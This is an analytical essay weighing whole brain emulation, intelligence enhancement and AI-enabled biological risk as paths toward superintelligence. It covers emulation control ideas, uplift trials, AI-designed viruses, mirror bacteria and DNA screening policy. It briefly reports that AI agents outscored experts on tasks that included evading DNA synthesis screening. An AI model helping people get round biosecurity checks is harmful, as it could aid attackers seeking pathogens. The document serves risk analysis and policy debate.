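Research on uploading, or whole brain emulation, may produce neuromorphic AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. Neuromorphic AI could well arrive before an uploaded mind, because a useful machine might need only a few of those methods, whereas a faithful copy of a person might need nearly all of them.

Supporters of emulation have long presented this coupling as a benefit. *Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for the field, listed AI and pattern recognition among emulation's practical applications. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* considered whether scientists should delay the research until people know if uploading is a good idea, and concluded that the near-term benefits probably outweigh the risks, partly because neuroscience advances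 medicine and AI.

Bostrom thought that developing neuromorphic AI this way would probably be bad. Its builders might copy parts of the brain that they did not understand, so the AI would have neither a clear design nor the complete values of a human being. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) mentions a more hopeful view, that AI with a brain-like architecture might be easier to align with human values. But a shared architecture can't be enough by itself, because even some humans, such as tyrants, have terrible values.

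The danger from this coupling depends on how likely emulation research is to produce neuromorphic AI instead of emulation. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent for AI designed from scratch, 10 per cent for the whole route through emulation and 40 per cent for neuromorphic AI. A push for emulation then lowers the overall risk only if the chance of getting neuromorphic AI is less than one in three.

The emulation stage might also be very short. In the discussion *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, one participant suggested that something more productive would become available almost as soon as emulations existed. If people improved an emulation enough, it would become a neuromorphic system rather than a copy of a brain. Anyone hoping that emulations would provide safety would then have to stop people from improving them, which would mean giving up most of their economic value.

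### Whether emulations would be safer

In chapter 14 of his 2014 book, Bostrom examined three advantages that emulations might have over other AI. One is that people might be able to predict what an emulation would do, because they have long experience of how humans behave. But they would know much less about a modified emulation, and engineers can try to design other AI so that people understand it.

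Emulations might also inherit human values. Bostrom doubted this, partly because a copy might be good enough to do profitable work before it was accurate enough to preserve the original's character. He also pointed out that humans are often not very nice. One reader of his book suggested considering elephants, which do not hunt or make war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

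The last supposed advantage was a slower transition, since emulations might be faster and more numerous than humans but no cleverer. A slower transition would give people more time to keep control, but would also make several rival powers more likely to emerge. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, thought emulation might instead arrive abruptly. That could happen if a nearly complete copy of a brain is useless until the last pieces are in place.

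The book also described methods of control that suit emulations. Researchers might adjust an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of drugs. They could test each enhancement on a few emulations and have unmodified ones check whether it had corrupted the test subjects. But these would be experiments on people, or something very like people. If careful teams refused to do them or had to wait for permission, less scrupulous teams might take the lead.

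Even safe emulations would not remove the risk from AI, because somebody would probably go on to build a more capable artificial mind. Bostrom called this a second transition. He expected it to be less explosive than a transition straight to AI, since emulations would already be fast and numerous. Emulations would also be closer to the new AI in ability, which should make the AI easier to control. And the group that led in emulation might be far enough ahead to build AI without much interference.

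If a direct transition to AI carries a 20 per cent risk and the transition to emulations carries 5 per cent, the later transition to AI must carry less than about 15.8 per cent for the longer route to be safer. If the transition to emulations carries 15 per cent, the later one must carry less than about 5.9 per cent. So emulations need to be quite safe or extremely good at alignment.

Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that its overall effect was unclear once the second transition was included. He thought promoting emulation made more sense for people who doubted that humans could solve the control problem and worried less about neuromorphic AI, a second transition or a world with several rival powers. It also made more sense for those who expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time and wanted superintelligence neither very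 early nor very late.

### Robin Hanson's economy of emulations

The economist Robin Hanson expected emulations to come first and to transform the economy without any one of them taking over. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he used standard economics to work out what would happen once companies could copy a skilled worker as easily as a file. Competition between copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of running them. Most emulations would be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people, and a typical one would think about a thousand times as fast as a human. The economy might double every month or so. Ordinary humans could no longer earn a living by working, but those who owned property could become rich.

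Hanson thought most emulations would find their lives worth living, although they would spend much of their time working. Bostrom had described a similar world in 2002 as a possible existential catastrophe. In his scenario, uploads that spent some of their resources on play, art or anything else unproductive would lose out to those that did not, until little that people value was left. He thought perhaps only a singleton could prevent this.

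Hanson's world has no such protector to keep nanotechnology and pathogens under control. Engineered pathogens could not infect emulations, but they would still threaten biological humans, and nanoweapons could destroy the computers that emulations ran on. Hanson thought this era might last only a year or two, which would leave little time for the danger to accumulate, but emulations could fit centuries of research and conflict into that period.

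His expectation that emulations would come first relied partly on slow progress in AI. Experts he asked typically said that their own part of the field had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability in twenty years. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. AI has since advanced much faster. His view of emulation was also unusual among leading AI researchers. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46 per cent chose whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from the 100 most cited authors in AI did.

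### How far emulation has come

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and even the work on fruit flies falls well short of uploading. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which only matches the behaviour. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably make one up. The distinction matters for safety because a machine could sound like a kind person without having that person's values.

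In March 2026 Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body. The simulated fly walked, groomed itself, turned towards a smell and ate. Eon based its brain model on one that Philip Shiu and others had published in 2024, using a map of 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

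Troitsky Variant's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) explains that the map did not supply everything that model needed. The map shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how strong the signals are or how learning changes them. The modellers therefore gave every neuron the same firing threshold and electrical properties. Even so, when they activated the model's sugar-detecting neurons, the activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube, as it does in a real fly. Experiments on living flies confirmed some of the model's other predictions but contradicted others.

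In September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system made by Google, the research institute HHMI Janelia and others. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Programmers soon had virtual flies playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at how these demonstrations worked and wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not go all the way from sensation to movement, and the fly playing Beat Saber had been trained on a single song and made little use of what it saw.

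Larger brains are much further off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest detailed map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. A human sample of about the same size contains some 16,000 identified cells, of which people have fully checked 104. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, even in a worm with 302. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal to remain extremely difficult, so researchers will have to learn to infer a cell's function from its structure. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

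Mapping brains is getting cheaper, largely because of AI. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human checking alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates about five years and $100 million for the whole map, thanks to better microscopy, proteins that mark each neuron with its own colour, and an AI program that traces neurons. At the same price per neuron, a human brain would cost about $120 billion to map, and the map would still not show how each cell behaves.

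The essay's author thinks that a human emulation is likely within a few decades. He took up the subject mainly hoping to make AI safer, but AI is developing so fast that he is now less sure emulation would help. AI is speeding up emulation research, along with much of biology, but the systems doing this are already closer to superintelligence than a map of a fly's brain is to an uploaded person. Emulation is therefore unlikely to come first unless people hold AI back for decades. The uploading exception is a reason to work on emulation during a long pause in AI, but not much reason to hurry nanotechnology today.

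### Making people cleverer first

People might also enhance human intelligence before they build superintelligence. Bostrom recommended intelligence augmentation in 2002, and by 2014 he had a more specific argument for it. Researchers can improve an AI's abilities by trial and error, but they may get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. They would have to foresee its failures by careful reasoning, so extra intelligence should help alignment more than it helps ordinary AI research.

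The objection to cognitive enhancement is that cleverer people would also build AI sooner. Suppose that people need 20 more years of work to build a superintelligence and 30 to learn how to align one. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, superintelligence arrives in 10 years and alignment in 15, so superintelligence still comes first. If enhancement triples the speed of alignment research but only doubles the speed of building AI, both take 10 years. The case for enhancement therefore depends on it speeding up alignment research more than AI development, and nobody has measured whether it would. One reason to expect that it would is that money and chips can make AI more capable even without many new ideas.

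Clever people may also be unwise or selfish. In 2000 Yudkowsky proposed using brain scans to teach people to notice when they were rationalising, which he hoped would make them less likely to be corrupted by power. He called these people Zetetics and thought it conceivable, though very unlikely, that a desperate government would hand nanotechnology over to them. If such training worked, it would be more useful for alignment than a higher IQ score, because a researcher with a deadline and a fortune at stake has strong motives to believe that a system is safe.

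Most of the stronger methods of enhancing intelligence are slow. In a 2014 paper, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by about 11.5 points on average, if geneticists could predict intelligence from genes much better than they could at the time. Selecting over several generations could raise IQ far more, but each generation takes decades. A laboratory might shorten this by growing eggs and sperm from embryonic cells and selecting again before any child was born, but the children would still have to grow up, and one born in 2027 would be only 23 in 2050. Yudkowsky expected the first people whose brains had been altered in childhood to start contributing around 2030.

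Waiting 25 years for such a generation would reduce humanity's chance of survival by about 5 per cent if the background risk is 0.2 per cent a year, and by about 22 per cent if it is 1 per cent. Suppose superintelligence carries a 50 per cent risk today. At the higher background risk, 25 years of work by everyone, including the first enhanced researchers, would have to reduce that risk to below about 36 per cent to make the wait worthwhile. Unenhanced researchers would have to do most of this work, because the enhanced ones would hardly have started their careers by then.

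Yudkowsky now favours this order. He and Soares have suggested enhancing human intelligence during the ban they want on advanced AI, so that cleverer people can solve alignment. He used to think nanotechnology set a deadline. Now that he doesn't, waiting several decades no longer looks hopeless to him, but the ban would have to last until the enhanced children had grown up.

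## Biological risk on the way to superintelligence

The strongest link between the technologies in this argument is now AI's effect on biology. AI systems that are not superintelligent already help people design proteins, read genomes and plan experiments. In 2003, Bostrom compared only a world with superintelligence and a world without it. He left out the years in between, when AI may be good enough to help people make pathogens but cannot yet protect everybody from them.

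AI may create its own period of vulnerability, years before a superintelligence could end it, because helping an attacker is much easier than protecting everyone. To help an attacker, an AI needs to know a great deal about viruses and explain it well. Protecting everyone would require it to detect outbreaks early, design vaccines and get factories and hospitals to deliver them, or else control what happens in laboratories all over the world.

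Biological attacks have been very rare so far. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, attributes this to most people not wanting to commit terrorism. The few who do seldom have the expertise and resources to make a biological weapon. Dario Amodei fears that AI will supply the expertise, and that sooner or later one of these people will use it to kill millions.

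### Whether AI helps beginners

Researchers usually measure this danger as "uplift", the improvement in people's results when they have AI as well as the internet. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes an early test of GPT-4 in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

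Later models helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). A standard test in this field has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it and beginners with AI scored 28 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. The beginners were getting much less from the models than the models could provide.

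Answering questions is very different from making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of what beginners can do in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and gave no technical help.

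Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the other group (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

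This is weak evidence that AI does not help, because only nine people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore make success less likely, though the analysis put the chance of some benefit at 85.5 per cent.

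Small gains could multiply over a long project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.9. Using the two ends of the interval instead gives 0.4 and 18. Real tasks are not independent, and the AI group did not complete the sequence more often. The trial does not show how much AI would help with a whole weapons project.

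The AI may have helped so little because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up by watching and practising. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. Another possible explanation is that the AI gave bad advice. SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, also described answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

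The second explanation makes the result less reassuring, because developers can correct wrong answers in the next model, while beginners need time to develop manual skill however good the instructions are. The trial's models came out in mid-2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since. But the researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, which is help a real attacker would not have.

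Newer evidence of the same quality is scarce. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the developer Reflection in November 2026, describes a trial of whether its Beam model helped beginners more than Kimi K3 did in writing a plan to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material help, but the trial cannot rule out such help because the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

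Comparing a new model with an existing one is a sensible way to judge a single release, since withholding Beam would achieve little if Kimi K3 were just as useful to an attacker. But repeating this comparison over many releases could hide a large change. If each of ten releases gave 10 per cent more help than the one before, every step would look small, but the tenth would give about 2.4 times as much help as the first.

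Skilled people may also be a greater worry than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. They would be more likely than a beginner to notice a wrong answer and ask a better question. In a separate project with the start-up Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. The beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial had struggled with the same kind of procedure, partly because the models gave them incorrect sequences. A pathogen that could threaten humanity's existence would probably come from skilled people, whom the trial did not study.

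### How developers rate their own models

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) said the company expected its coming models to reach a "High" level of capability. OpenAI was worried about models that could help people with minimal expertise recreate known biological threats. In July it gave the rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as a precaution and without proof that the system could give such help. Anthropic and Google also tightened their safeguards that year because they could no longer rule out the danger.

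The trial was taking place that same summer, and it found no significant benefit from models of roughly the same generation. The rating was still defensible, because OpenAI was asking whether it could rule out the danger, and the trial could not rule out even a 2.6-fold improvement at a typical task. When a wrong guess could kill millions of people, a company has good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive. But a precautionary rating should not be treated as evidence that the danger is real, which can easily happen once several companies have issued one.

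Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, also distinguish between a model's ability to help people make known biological and chemical weapons and its ability to help them make new ones. This distinction matters more for the argument about superintelligence than for ordinary security policy. Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520 alone, and humanity survived it. A recreated disease could cause an enormous disaster, but a threat to humanity's existence would probably require something new and much worse.

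Experts disagree about how close the danger is. Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek summary of an analysis in that newspaper, reports that the synthetic biologist Drew Endy considers the effect of present chatbots relatively limited, but thinks this could change as models built specifically for biology improve. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that he expects a major shock from AI in biology within a year, possibly even a large biological attack. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that nobody has shown publicly that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself. But in September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts to misuse its models by users who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons.

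### Viruses designed with AI

Genome models, which learn from DNA as chatbots learn from text, can propose sequences that do not exist in nature, whereas chatbots mostly explain what biologists already know. In 2025 scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used genome models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to human cells. The models produced about 700,000 candidates, according to TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026). The scientists made 285 of them, and 16 (about 6 per cent) were working viruses.

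Members of the team behind those models then founded a company, Radical Numerics, which redesigned part of an existing phage. It reported that 69.9 per cent of one group of AI-designed versions worked, compared with 4.8 per cent of versions with random changes. Altering one part is easier than writing a whole genome, so the 69.9 per cent figure does not show a twelvefold improvement in AI's ability to design viruses. In October 2026 the company announced that a patient with a drug-resistant infection had received some of its phages, but it has not disclosed whether the patient recovered. The microbiologist Brandon Berryhill warned in IBTimes UK's *Could AI Kill Superbugs?* that laboratory results cannot reliably predict what a synthetic phage will do in a human infection.

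That warning applies to weapons as well. A scientist can find out within days whether a phage kills bacteria in a dish, and can try hundreds of designs. The only comparable test of whether a new virus would spread from person to person around the world would be to release it. So although working phages show that AI can write a functioning genome, they are not evidence that it could design a virus capable of causing a pandemic.

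Small biological models raise a problem for plans to slow AI down. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that general-purpose models need huge data centres, whereas a relatively small model trained on good biological data can design phages. Rules that apply only to the largest AI systems would not cover such small models, so a long pause in the race to superintelligence could leave biological AI advancing at full speed.

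### Mirror life

The danger that most resembles grey goo is a mirror bacterium, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might thrive outside the laboratory, because immune systems and natural enemies recognise their targets largely by shape. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their field but changed their minds after analysing the danger.

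The scientists thought that making a mirror organism was at least a decade away and would require major advances and large investments. They were also uncertain how dangerous it would be, since no one has observed such an organism. It would start with a disadvantage, because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. According to Kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026), British scientific advisers noted that the mirrored structure that helps it avoid the immune system might also make it worse at infecting cells. This analysis is more careful than the analysis of grey goo in the 1990s, and it rests on biology that people can study now.

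The warning has since gained wide support. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, has said nearly everyone agrees that creating mirror life is "a very, very bad idea". In 2026, scientific advisers to the United Nations warned of possibly catastrophic consequences, and RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone from ever making it. Scientists still want to work with individual mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting medicines. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing the organisms is proving harder than one might think. Because the useful research and the dangerous goal are linked, a ban has to draw a line somewhere between them.

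Mirror life directly challenges premise 1, that humanity will develop each dangerous technology sooner or later. The people best able to build a mirror bacterium decided not to, at least ten years before they could have. Their task was easier than stopping superintelligence, because a mirror bacterium offers hardly any military or commercial advantage and its makers would be among its likely victims. Even so, their restraint may not last. If AI made the research five times faster, ten years of work would take two, and far fewer people would need to cooperate to do it.

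### Whether defence is keeping pace

People who want to make a virus from its sequence usually have to buy DNA, so companies that sell it can check what each customer is ordering. On 5 November 2026 the United States government issued a policy that requires this checking for researchers who receive federal life-sciences funding. They must buy from certified suppliers, who have to screen orders above a minimum length, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. New machines that make DNA in a laboratory must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.

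As NTI's title suggests, the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so suppliers who sell only to them have little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Endy called the change real progress but doubted whether the standards institute in charge would get enough money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that many DNA machines are already in use and that people can alter organisms without ordering new DNA. She wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also help against natural epidemics.

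The timing matters as much as the gaps. The government published an earlier screening framework in April 2024, and an executive order in May 2025 required officials to revise or replace it. The replacement arrived 15 months after the order's deadline and takes full effect in October 2027. By then, the models in Hong and colleagues' trial will be more than two years old. AI is also becoming a tool for evading the checks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outscored the median human expert on tasks that included evading DNA screening. NTI wants the government to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

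Many of the companies involved are asking for regulation, so politics does not fully explain the delay. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing a letter that called for legally required screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both chambers of Congress have bipartisan bills, and similar efforts are under way in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American requirements could also spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

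AI might help more directly with vaccines and early warning. In October 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect new threats sooner and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million, mostly in access to their models. Another £65 million will go to disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Radical Numerics claims to have a model that can recognise natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

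These are budgets, plans and a company's claim about its own product, so it is too early to know how much they will improve safety. The evidence that AI adds to the danger is also incomplete, since the large improvements are in written tests and the best laboratory trial found no clear effect. It seems fairly clear that AI's knowledge of biology is growing faster than governments are closing known gaps. AI can speed up vaccine design much more than the clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution that must follow. Sella Nevo of RAND thinks there is still time to build preventive systems, though nobody knows how quickly the danger will grow.

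### Which capabilities come first

A supporter of the original argument could reply that if the years before superintelligence are dangerous, people should get through them as fast as possible. An invented example shows when this is right. Suppose the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from pathogens is 0.1 per cent with present AI. Once AI can guide attackers through the whole process, the risk rises to 1 per cent, or to 0.2 per cent if strong defences exist. Those defences take six years to build. An aligned superintelligence removes the risk.

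| Path | AI that can guide attackers becomes available | Superintelligence arrives | Biological risk before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry everything | After 2 years | After 4 years | 2.2% |
| Slow everything | After 4 years | After 12 years | 3.5% |
| Slow everything, and withhold dangerous biological help until defences are ready | After 6 years | After 12 years | 1.8% |

In this example, hurrying carries less biological risk than a general slowdown. But if an early superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk, the slowdown is safer overall as long as eight more years of alignment work reduce that risk below about 18.9 per cent. The third path has less biological risk than either of the other two, although it lasts three times as long as the first. It applies differential technological development to the parts of AI.

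The third path is weakest in its assumption that developers can withhold capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already give some advanced capabilities only to users they have vetted, which lets vaccine researchers keep working. But vetting fails if one developer releases a comparable model that anyone can download and modify. If that happened in the fourth year, the third path would become the second.

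Synthetic biology is arriving alongside AI and partly because of it, so hurrying AI also brings forward some of the biological danger. This changes what follows from the early argument, which depended on people being able to build superintelligence before they had to deal with engineered pathogens, so that it could protect them. Premise 3 may still be true of the finished superintelligence, which may be the best hope against a pathogen that no ordinary defence could stop, but it would offer no protection until it was built.

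The practical choice is which AI capabilities and which defences come first. Before AI can guide a beginner through the rest of the work, governments can require every DNA supplier to screen orders. Developers can give vaccine designers and disease monitors access to a new model months before the public gets it. While mirror bacteria are still years away, laboratories can agree where research on mirror molecules must stop. Each of these steps can fail, but people can take them now, without first solving alignment.
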